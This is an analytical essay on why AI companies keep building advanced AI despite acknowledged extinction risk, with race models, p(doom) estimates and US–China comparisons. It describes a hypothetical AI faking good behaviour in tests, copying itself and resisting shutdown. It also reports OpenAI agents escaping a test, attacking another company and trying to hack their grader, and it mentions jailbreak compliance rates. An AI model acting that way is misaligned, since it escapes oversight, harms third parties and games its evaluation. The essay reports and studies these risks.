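# Reasons for building advanced AI despite acknowledged extinction risk, and how well they hold up

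## What developers admit, and what a good reason would have to show

Several companies are trying to build advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, although some of their own leaders and researchers say that it could kill everyone. The two discussed most here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 and which makes Claude. Both are frontier developers, which means they train AI models at or near the most capable level yet reached. Their researchers worry less about the models on sale today than about superintelligence, AI that would far exceed the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Extinction risk is the probability that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. The companies and their defenders give various reasons for building the technology anyway, including that a less careful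 company would otherwise get there first, that AI will cure diseases, and that democracies need it before dictatorships have it.

### The statements of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, before any of his shares in the company vested. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage in making a language model, and he wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake for civilisation. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared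 that a company under pressure to race would start to skip steps.

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science (the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend), replied that Coxon was right. According to Axios's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and he added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He thought the company was trying its best. He also said, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, that the risk from current models was low and that he was concerned about what they might soon help to build.

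A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers generally believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. He added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

Anthropic itself uses more guarded language. When it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers and operators did not take enough care, a passage that Boston 25 News quoted in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The blogger thezvi read the whole filing and judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was playing the danger down. If so, the filing is evidence against the common suspicion that developers talk about extinction mainly to make their products sound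 powerful and their shares valuable, since a company with that aim would have reason to stress the danger to investors. This evidence is far from conclusive, because lawyers write prospectuses and have their own reasons for caution.

### What the percentages measure

People in the field call their personal estimate of disaster "p(doom)". These estimates cover different outcomes, though newspapers tend to compare them as if they were the same. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known figure at a public event in September 2025. Axios, in *Amodei on AI* (2025), reported that he saw a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go really, really well. A lasting tyranny or a collapse that left billions alive would presumably count as going really badly, so 25% is an upper limit on the extinction risk he sees. Elon Musk, whose company makes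 the Grok models, has put the chance as high as 20%, and Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2025), described this as the chance that AI could destroy the world. Neither man's figure has a time frame.

The estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his early work on AI and left Google in 2023, is even harder to pin down. He usually says 10 to 20%, but reports differ on what that figure measures. In one interview that Fortune covered, it was the chance that AI systems "take over". Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat* reports that on BBC radio he gave it as the chance that they wipe out humanity, and puts the danger within the next 30 years. Another Fortune article gives it as the chance that they wipe out humans once superintelligence exists. If superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving, a 20% risk after its arrival would add only 10 percentage points to the overall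 risk. Hinton has also said that his own estimate is above 50% and that he gives the lower range to allow for the views of people who disagree with him.

An AI takeover might not cause human extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that without better alignment he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence. Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him as writing that "most people could die" if that happened, which is a possibility rather than a prediction and falls short of extinction. Hubinger's figure is the most exact of all these because it covers the death of everyone over a ten-year period.

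Such numbers are rough and vary widely. Hinton calls his own a "wild guess". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, thinks AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, while the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99.99%. Surveys are no more reliable. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers for the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly severe, and Nolan gives the typical answer as 5%. The answer rose to 10% when the question named loss of control as the cause. One cause cannot be more likely than all causes combined, so the respondents were clearly not using a worked-out model.

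The numbers are therefore poor evidence of how dangerous AI is, but they are much better evidence of what its builders believe, which matters a good deal when judging their conduct. Someone who thinks a project has a one in ten chance of killing everyone has to justify it given that risk, even if the true risk later proves to be far lower.

### How AI could kill everyone

Hubinger did not spell out in his post how extinction would come about, as GDN Online pointed out. Researchers generally describe two routes.

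One is loss of control. Engineers train an AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, as they would with ordinary software. Their current methods can, as Marks put it, nudge a model towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align it. If a very capable system came out of training with a goal that its developers did not intend, being found out or switched off would get in the way of that goal. The system might therefore behave well in tests, copy itself to computers that its developers do not control and resist shutdown. With enough copies and resources, it could then make biological weapons or wreck the infrastructure that keeps people fed. It could do this without hating anyone, because people might be in the way or depend on things that it was using for something else.

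Some evidence supports the early steps in this story. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes how the agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm, no better aligned but more capable, could take over the entire internet. The last steps, from there to everyone's death, are supported only by argument. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios noted, found that AI systems at the time could not make humanity lose control.

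The other route is misuse, which requires no fault in the AI. Few people know how to design a pathogen that would spread widely and kill most of those it infected, and hardly any of them want to. A capable model could give that knowledge to someone who does want to. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, and they watch for people who make them. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). But nobody can monitor how people use a model that anyone can download and run on a private computer. Alignment is also only a partial remedy, because a system that faithfully does what its user intends will do so for a murderer, unless its developers have made their own intentions override the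 user's. To cause extinction, though, an attack would have to reach every isolated community on Earth, or set off further disasters that did. Misuse therefore seems more likely to cause mass death than extinction.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human input, could make both dangers arrive sooner. Amodei says that it is starting to happen across the industry and that AI's help in building the next generation is the main cause of a sharp acceleration since roughly the summer of 2026. He is using the term loosely, since people still direct much of the work. CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, wrote in October that AI could not yet do this by itself. Researchers worry partly that each generation will arrive before anyone has properly examined the last. Flaws could also pass from one model to the next,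 and Anthropic warned investors that such errors might be "difficult to detect or remediate".

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that AI agents can become superintelligent on their own, given how uneven the models' abilities are. He describes an agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. He thinks the danger comes from one narrow type of agent, which has hacking tools, few restrictions and no supervision for days at a time. The acceleration that Amodei reports is evidence against Newport's doubt about superintelligence, though faster research need not lead to it. If Newport is right, most of the extinction risk disappears, along with much of the benefit that developers promise. He still wants the companies to stop building the type of agent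 he considers dangerous.

### Motive and justification

Marks attributed developers' decision to continue to commercial incentives, mixed with a belief that less responsible developers are in the race and will abuse the technology or build it less safely. Commercial incentives explain the decision but do not justify it, because one company's profit gives the rest of humanity no reason to put up with the danger. The belief about rivals may also be a motive, but if it is true, it might show that building is the right thing to do.

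A person's motive for doing something doesn't determine whether it is justified. A surgeon who operates for the fee may still be doing an operation that the patient needs. Newport suspects that the leaders of these companies see themselves as prophets of a coming machine god, but even if they do, the argument about rivals is as strong as it was before. Sincerity doesn't improve a bad argument either, just as a surgeon's devotion doesn't make a useless operation worthwhile. After releasing a new model in July 2025, Musk said that even if AI turned out not to be good, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", Axios reported. Even if Musk was sincere, his wish to see it happen doesn't justify the risk to people who would rather not.

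Money is still a reason to check the arguments carefully. According to Nolan, Anthropic's share sale could value the company at close to $2 trillion, and people tend to be less critical of an argument when they profit from its conclusion. Coxon told Axios that what sometimes felt to him like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped his colleagues justify pressing ahead.

### The choices open to a developer

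According to the Associated Press, Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team that same September, said many of the safety researchers he knows think that either their companies stop and less conscientious people take their place, or they continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. These two options leave out much of what a developer could do.

A developer can train and release models as fast as money and computing power allow. It can also slow down on its own, by testing each model for longer before training the next or by avoiding the most hazardous work. Newport proposes a slowdown of this kind and thinks it would cost the companies almost no revenue. The share filing suggests otherwise. As thezvi reads it, AI that improves AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

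A unilateral stop goes further, with one developer ceasing frontier work while its rivals continue, though it might still sell its existing models and study how to make them safe. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by July 2026 America's leading AI developers were coming to agree that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that no single company could risk slowing down alone.

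The remaining option is a coordinated slowdown, in which several developers or states slow down together under rules that outsiders can check. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a letter that month asking the US government to help develop the tools for one. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, as thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In September Amodei went further and wrote that the industry must slow down. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. He also called for common limits among companies in democratic countries, followed by a global agreement. He did not propose halting training, but argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed, and Musk called Amodei right, as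 the Financial Express reported in *‘We must slow the pace’*.

Their agreement changes what a reason for building has to show. Even if an argument shows that a unilateral stop would achieve nothing, it may have no force against a coordinated slowdown. A developer can consistently hold that it should build while there is no agreement to slow down and that there should be one. But it is then obliged to make a serious effort to bring one about, and it cannot cite the lack of one as a reason to go at full speed if working more slowly would be safer.

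### Five questions for any reason

The following questions are working tools for testing a reason, not an established standard in ethics or law. Someone who rejects one can still use the others.

1. Is its premise true? "Someone else will build it" is a prediction about particular companies and governments, and evidence can make it more or less likely.
2. Does it favour building over each alternative? Beating a unilateral stop is not enough if slower work or a coordinated slowdown would do better.
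3. How much risk would it license? With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to an expected 800 million deaths, before anyone counts future generations. A benefit large enough to outweigh a risk of one in a thousand may fall well short of outweighing that. A reason that would permit any risk at all needs especially close inspection.
4. Could any rival use it equally well? Two companies can each say that the other is less careful, but they cannot both be right. If every developer relies on the same reason, their combined conduct may produce the race that each of them gives as its excuse.
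5. Whose interests and consent does it leave out? Building might be best on balance and still wrong some of the people who would bear the risk, most of whom have never agreed to it.

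## "If we stop, someone less careful will build it"

The belief about rivals that Marks described becomes an argument for building once someone adds that the world is safer with a careful developer in the race than without one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) makes this argument cautiously. It says that slowing the technology down would probably be good if anyone could do it effectively, but that a slowdown that "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically" could leave everyone less safe. A company could pause on its own immediately, but Favaro and Clark expect that to accomplish much less than a joint pause, because it would change which company was in front without starting the wider deliberation they think is missing.

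They are arguing against a unilateral stop, not a coordinated slowdown. They write that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The reasoning has the same form whether the rival is another American company or a Chinese one.

### When stopping is safer

The argument depends on whether extinction is more likely if a developer continues or if it stops. Let R be the total risk if it continues, including the risk from its rivals. Let q be the chance that rivals build advanced AI anyway after it stops, and r the risk if they do. If nobody builds it, the risk from AI is zero, so the risk after the developer stops is q × r. Stopping is safer when q × r is less than R.

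Suppose the extinction risk is 10% if the developer continues (R) and 15% if it stops and rivals build instead (r). Continuing and stopping are equally risky when the chance that rivals build anyway (q) is 10/15, or two thirds. If that chance is 90%, stopping leaves a risk of 13.5%, so the developer should continue. If it is only 50%, stopping leaves a risk of 7.5%, so the developer should stop.

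The break-even q depends only on the ratio of R to r. A developer that put R at 40% and r at 60% would get the same answer as one that put them at 10% and 15%, so the argument can justify taking a very large risk. The size of the risk limits the argument only when R is high. Since r cannot exceed 100%, a developer that puts R at 90% has to be at least 90% sure that rivals would go ahead. If rivals are as dangerous as the developer, so that r equals R, stopping is safer if there is any chance that they would not build.

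R also has to cover the whole race, not just the next model. A company that accepts a 10% risk five times has accepted a total risk of 41%. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from this accumulation that people should refuse such risks from the start, with narrow exceptions. One reader replied that a lab expects success to end the gambles, because safe superintelligence would prevent later ones. That reply is fair if the lab does expect this, but the lab should then count every gamble up to that point.

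A company can underestimate R by considering only the risk from its own work. Suppose that only the first company to build superintelligence matters, that the careful developer has a one in three chance of being first, and that the risk is 15% if a rival is first. The rivals then contribute 10 percentage points to R, so R can be 10% only if the careful developer carries no risk. If it is half as dangerous as they are, R is 12.5% and the break-even q rises to 83%. A careful company that will probably lose the race does little for safety by competing, unless its presence also makes the others more careful, which is a separate argument.

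### What an exit would change

The developer's choice can change both r and q, which have been fixed so far. Its presence may speed up its rivals by showing them what is possible or by threatening their business. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If rivals would go more slowly without the developer, its exit would give researchers more of the time for alignment work that Amodei wants, and r would be lower. An exit might also shock governments into passing rules, which would lower q. The table keeps R at 10% and shows how large each change has to be.

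| Assumption | q | r | Risk after stopping | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals very likely to build | 0.90 | 15% | 13.5% | Continue |
| Rivals as likely as not to build | 0.50 | 15% | 7.5% | Stop |
| Rivals slower once the developer has gone | 0.90 | 11% | 9.9% | Stop, barely |
| Exit makes strict rules much likelier | 0.65 | 15% | 9.8% | Stop, barely |
| Smaller shifts in both | 0.80 | 12% | 9.6% | Stop |

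An exit could also have the opposite effect. The company's researchers might take jobs at its rivals, and its suppliers would sell the rivals the chips it no longer wanted. If most of the careful people left the field instead, r could rise.

The events of September 2026 give some idea of what a departure can do. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits Coxon's resignation with taking safety concerns into the mainstream, but it did not produce a speed limit. President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the agreement six companies signed at the White House on 29 September was voluntary and covered internal controls, audits and board oversight. Closing a frontier company would presumably attract far more attention than one researcher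 leaving, but it still seems optimistic to expect one company's exit to cut q from 0.9 to below two thirds. The smaller shifts in the last row are easier to believe.

### Models of the race

Economists have tried to work out how competition affects these quantities. Their models descend from the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams race to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety, wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. Enmity, e, measures how much each team minds losing. At 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The range of the teams' capabilities, μ, is large when skill matters more than cutting corners.

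If a team knows nobody's capability, not even its own, trimming its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the amount trimmed divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s times e to it. The trim also adds danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n. The gain and the added danger balance when s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. At this equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity in the two-team case reduces the chance of disaster to zero.

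This is a problem for the replacement argument. A developer convinced that a rival's victory would be a calamity has high enmity, which in the model leads teams to give up safety. The teams also have no fixed character, since each is as careful as the competition allows. If real companies resemble them, the careful developer will become less careful as the race tightens, as Coxon feared, and the gap between R and r will shrink.

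*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a near-synonym of advanced AI. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. The paper assumes that being first is enormously valuable. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

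They also find a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, yet firms keep racing. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that they do so because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Suppose, for illustration, that a firm values winning at 1 and catastrophe at −10, and that AI has a 20% chance of causing catastrophe whoever builds it. If its rival is building and the firm stays out, its expected value is −2. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, its expected value is −1.6. Joining is better for the firm, although both firms would prefer the 0 they would get if neither built. But the improvement of 0.4 comes entirely from the firm's own expected winnings. The chance of catastrophe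 is 20% either way, so joining makes nobody else safer. The model explains how a company's leaders can sincerely fear AI and still build it, but to justify their decision, one would have to add that their taking part lowers the risk.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also adds to the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical size. With few firms, more money or computing power can make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. In a crowded race, more resources increase the danger, so investors who fund a crowded field may make it more dangerous even if the companies they back spend part of the money on safety.

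Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between identical labs from the point when AI automates machine learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs racing at full speed finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, an illustrative figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With two labs, the race takes about 28 months and the risk falls to 53%. With four, it takes under 15 months and the risk rises to 81%. In the terms used above, R is 75% and r is 53%, so if one of the three labs left, it would reduce the risk even if the other two were certain to continue.

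That result counts against the replacement argument less than it seems to, because Gan's model assumes that all labs are equally careful, while the argument relies on some being less careful than others. The model does show how large that difference would have to be for the argument to hold, since a lab that leaves the race also reduces the competitive pressure on the rest. That reduction does not appear in every model. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the economists behind the AGI model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. Whether a race with one fewer company is safer depends on assumptions that nobody has yet tested on AI companies.

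### Whether rivals would press on

Setting q at 0.9 treats rivals' behavior as fixed. But rivals would die in a catastrophe too, and if they know that, one company's decision to stop might change what they want to do.

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by building, no matter what the other side does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post of August 2026, shows that this holds only when the risk is low. Suppose a world where nobody builds is worth 0, winning is a gain of W, doom is a loss of D, and p is the chance that whoever builds superintelligence fails to align it. A side that builds while the other has stopped can expect (1 − p)W − pD. This is negative, and so worse than not building, when p is above W/(W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%.

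Above it, a side that knows the other has stopped would rather stop too, but it would still build if the other were building, so each needs assurance that the other will stop. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will settle for rabbits if they doubt one another. The leaders of two frontier developers have described their position similarly. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said "I think so". Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

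In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh quote that exchange and analyse a race between two firms that care only about profit. A firm whose rival has stopped will stop too once the rate of disaster exceeds the rate at which further development would raise its profits. If each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, neither goes past the point where stopping together makes sense. This is good news for a company thinking of stopping first, but the risk must be high before a rival will follow. If further development would raise a firm's profits by 50% a year, the firm would carry on until the rate of disaster exceeded 50% a year. The LessWrong post gets a threshold as low as 10% because its decision-makers care about avoiding doom for its own sake. Whether a rival would follow therefore depends on what its leaders value as well as how dangerous they think AI is.

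Whether firms race also depends on what they can see of each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, if news of a stop travels slowly, both firms may race until disaster arrives, because a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to notice in time. If each firm thinks the other is likely to be a fanatic that will never stop, they always race until disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race when risk is low, keep pace with safety research when risk is high, and could do either at levels in between. Hiding new capabilities until release makes restraint harder to sustain, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone reacts.

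Favaro and Clark emphasise the same difficulty. They write that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company could take the lead by secretly continuing while others paused. A credible pause would also need terms for what starts it, what ends it and who decides. They note that earlier arms control regimes took decades to build.

In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, teams become more reckless when they know one another's capabilities. With two teams, and μ and e at 1, that knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. This doesn't contradict the argument above, because the model's teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to what a rival does next. A company can feel pressed to hurry when it knows a competitor is close behind, but if it can check that the competitor has stopped, it can stop too.

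The replacement argument is stronger because there are more than two frontier developers. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. One capable company whose leaders think the danger is imaginary could keep q high even if all the others wanted to stop. The more careful developers could still slow that company down through governments. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca, that company leaders are wrong to think nobody can stop the race. He pointed to computer chips, because a company needs huge numbers of them to continue at anything like the present pace.

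### Who counts as careful

Krueger listed "If we don't do it, somebody else will" among the reasons that companies carry on, but every company can give this reason. Only one of them can be the most careful, yet each can be right that the others would continue, because the others accept the same argument. The high probability they assign to others continuing is then a result of their own reasoning.

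A company that claims to be safer than its rivals, such as Anthropic, may be right even if a reckless company makes the same claim. But the argument then depends on a comparison that the company is badly placed to judge, because even an honest company knows its own precautions in detail and sees its rivals mostly through their failures. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and objects to letting the industry police itself.

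Outside inspection would help, and OpenAI has matched Anthropic's promise to give evaluators employee-like access. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Until evaluators can compare several companies on the same terms, the size of the gap between R and r will remain largely a matter of opinion.

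Some critics think the gap is real but too small to matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this view in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that no team using anything like modern methods could build superintelligence without catastrophe, and that Anthropic looks cautious only in comparison with other companies. If they are right, R and r are both close to 100%, and stopping is better unless rivals are almost certain to succeed. But the same page supports one premise of the replacement argument, that a developer cannot assume its careless rivals will fail on their own. It cites Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and the flaws in Boeing's 737 MAX to show that companies can cut corners and remain formidable competitors.

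### Keeping pace and pulling ahead

Even if all the premises are true, they justify only as much speed as it takes to stop less careful developers from building advanced AI first. A developer level with its rivals has a reason not to fall far behind. One that is already ahead could test its models for longer without being overtaken, as long as some of its lead remained. The fear that others will catch up gives it no reason to widen the gap by releasing a stronger model.

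Slowing down may also set companies back less than they suppose. In Gan's model, a lab that halves the share of its computing power devoted to capability research, from 50% to 25%, finishes only about four months later, because total computing power keeps growing. Its chance of winning the commercial prize would fall from 33% to about 27% under Gan's formula if its two rivals changed nothing. These figures come from one hypothetical race, but they show that a lab has a wide range of options between full speed and a complete stop.

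Rivals might also change their pace in response. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues find that a firm that convincingly commits to moving more cautiously can lead its competitors to slow down too, sometimes leaving all of them better off. Gan's results are less encouraging. If one of three labs slows down slightly, the others slow down only if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what each lab keeps regardless. Otherwise, they speed up. If the lab slows down a lot, the others also slow down, but not enough to match it. A rule binding all three has a much larger effect, lengthening the race to 69 months and cutting the risk from 75% to 6%.

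Defenders of a faster pace say that a lead allows a company to be cautious. Armstrong and his colleagues' model partly supports them. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's level of safety rises in proportion to its lead over the second team. A company also cannot see what its rivals have not released, so it may want a margin for error. But a lead makes the world safer only if the company eventually gives it up to be more careful. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei says that Anthropic has at times given up substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and also accepts that a company can set an example from second place. If that is right, Anthropic does not need to be first in order to set an example.

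### Who accepts the argument

The argument persuades people, such as Amodei, who think that the danger is serious, that it depends heavily on who builds AI, and that nobody can stop the other builders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with fixed odds, and says that because many actors can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. The argument does not persuade those who think alignment is hopeless with present methods, because they see little difference between one builder and another. Others accept the premise about rivals but conclude that the race should be stopped for everyone. The reader who answered the LessWrong post on extinction risk agreed that a lab has little power to pause AI by itself, and for that reason favoured working towards a global pause that might last for decades. The supplement to Yudkowsky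 and Soares's book holds that a company which feels forced to race should be begging world leaders to end the race.

Asking what a developer would do if every rival stopped helps show how much it relies on this argument. Favaro and Clark said Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause as well. In November Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", citing authoritarian states that might get there first. Mowshowitz takes him to mean a pause that China did not join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone, and suspects he would not. If Mowshowitz is right, the carelessness of rivals would explain only part of Amodei's decision to build, and the rest of his case would have to come from the benefits he thinks AI can bring people.

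## Keeping democratic countries ahead of China

Many people who want the United States to lead in AI would want this even if Chinese companies were just as careful as American ones, because they fear what the Chinese Communist Party would do with powerful AI that worked as intended. If the extinction risk were 10% no matter who built advanced AI first, a democracy couldn't justify building it by pointing to careless rivals, but it might still have a reason to build it to prevent a permanent dictatorship.

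### How AI could make a dictatorship permanent

Dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that AI would remove this limit. Armed drones could follow every citizen, and AI could read all electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government. He also fears that if one state's military controlled millions of AI systems smarter than any Nobel Prize winner, and no other state had anything similar, that state might be able to impose a dictatorship on the whole world.

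Amodei is not confident that nuclear weapons would deter an attacker, because AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. He thinks the defenders' own drones and cyberdefences would work only if their AI were about as powerful as the attacker's, and he worries that whoever is ahead will keep extending their lead as each generation of AI helps to build the next. He concludes that no authoritarian country should reach that stage first.

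Staying ahead of China gives democracies a reason to build only if China would build anyway. Amodei thinks it would. He writes that authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democratic world stopped, and he does not see how anyone could persuade them to stop. He therefore wants to deny China advanced chips and the machines to make them for a few years, which would give democracies a "buffer" they could use to build more carefully while still winning comfortably.

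Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes a favourable scenario in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. In this scenario, the US closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. In the other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic thinks such a close race would make companies less careful and governments more reluctant to regulate them. It also expects safety talks with China to go best when the US is far ahead.

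Some of the paper's evidence belongs to the argument about careless rivals. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. In a US government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies could fix these problems by taking more care, but they would still answer to the Chinese government.

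### Dictatorship weighed against extinction

If racing adds to the extinction risk, its defenders have to say how much extra risk a smaller chance of dictatorship is worth. For someone who considers a permanent world dictatorship half as bad as extinction and expects racing to make one 10 percentage points less likely, racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than 5 percentage points to the extinction risk. If they considered the dictatorship a tenth as bad, the limit would be 1 point. Amodei's argument depends on how bad dictatorship is compared with extinction and how much less likely racing makes it, but he estimates neither.

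The case for racing also depends on reducing the overall risk of tyranny. After the Chinese Communist Party, Amodei worries most about democracies with strong AI industries, because AI could let a government bypass the soldiers and officials who would otherwise refuse to act against their own people. He notes that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding, and he also worries about AI companies. An American victory would therefore reduce the risk of tyranny from China but increase the risk from the American government and AI companies. He may well be right that the Chinese risk is larger, but only the difference between the two counts in favour of racing.

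A lead also does little to protect people in China from their own government. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, China matches the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030, and its government could then automate repression. Amodei recognises that countries which cannot conquer one another could still oppress their own citizens indefinitely. He argues that a dominant democratic coalition could contain the autocracies and limit their abuses. That is a much more ambitious goal than staying ahead, and Beijing could reasonably see it as a threat.

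### What six to nine months can buy

Estimates of the American lead in late 2026 fall well short of Anthropic's target. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported in September that Western experts generally put it at around six months. In November, the writer Dan Wang estimated six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from an average gap of seven months between public releases and adds about two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for a while.

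If China keeps its present pace, a seven-month lead gives the US at most seven extra months for safety work. The US could stop development completely for seven months or work at half speed for fourteen, and either way China would catch up. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of alignment work, which is longer than the present lead. He also wants to win comfortably, so the US could not use the whole lead.

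China might not keep its present pace, however, because its companies learn so much from American ones. ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that distillation cuts that lead in half. Chinese companies can also wait for training data to get cheaper, or copy methods that American companies have already shown to work.

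If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months of testing, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American companies' computing power would probably shrink the lead, but ChinaTalk does not expect them to eliminate it. These estimates rely on limited evidence about how much distillation helps. But if they are roughly right, the US could slow its own companies down without any agreement with China.

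The US lead may also be growing. The Straits Times' *China AI performance gap with US likely to widen* reported in December that the US had tightened its chip controls in November, including on chips that Chinese companies use remotely in South-east Asian data centres. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence expect the gap to widen in 2027, and the Chinese company Tencent has said its model training will slow.

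A lead of a few months can help a country defend itself. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. Anthropic says the model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Chinese state hackers could have found bugs like these before anyone fixed them. But this benefit comes from defenders getting each new capability before attackers do, and a country can achieve that without developing new capabilities as fast as possible.

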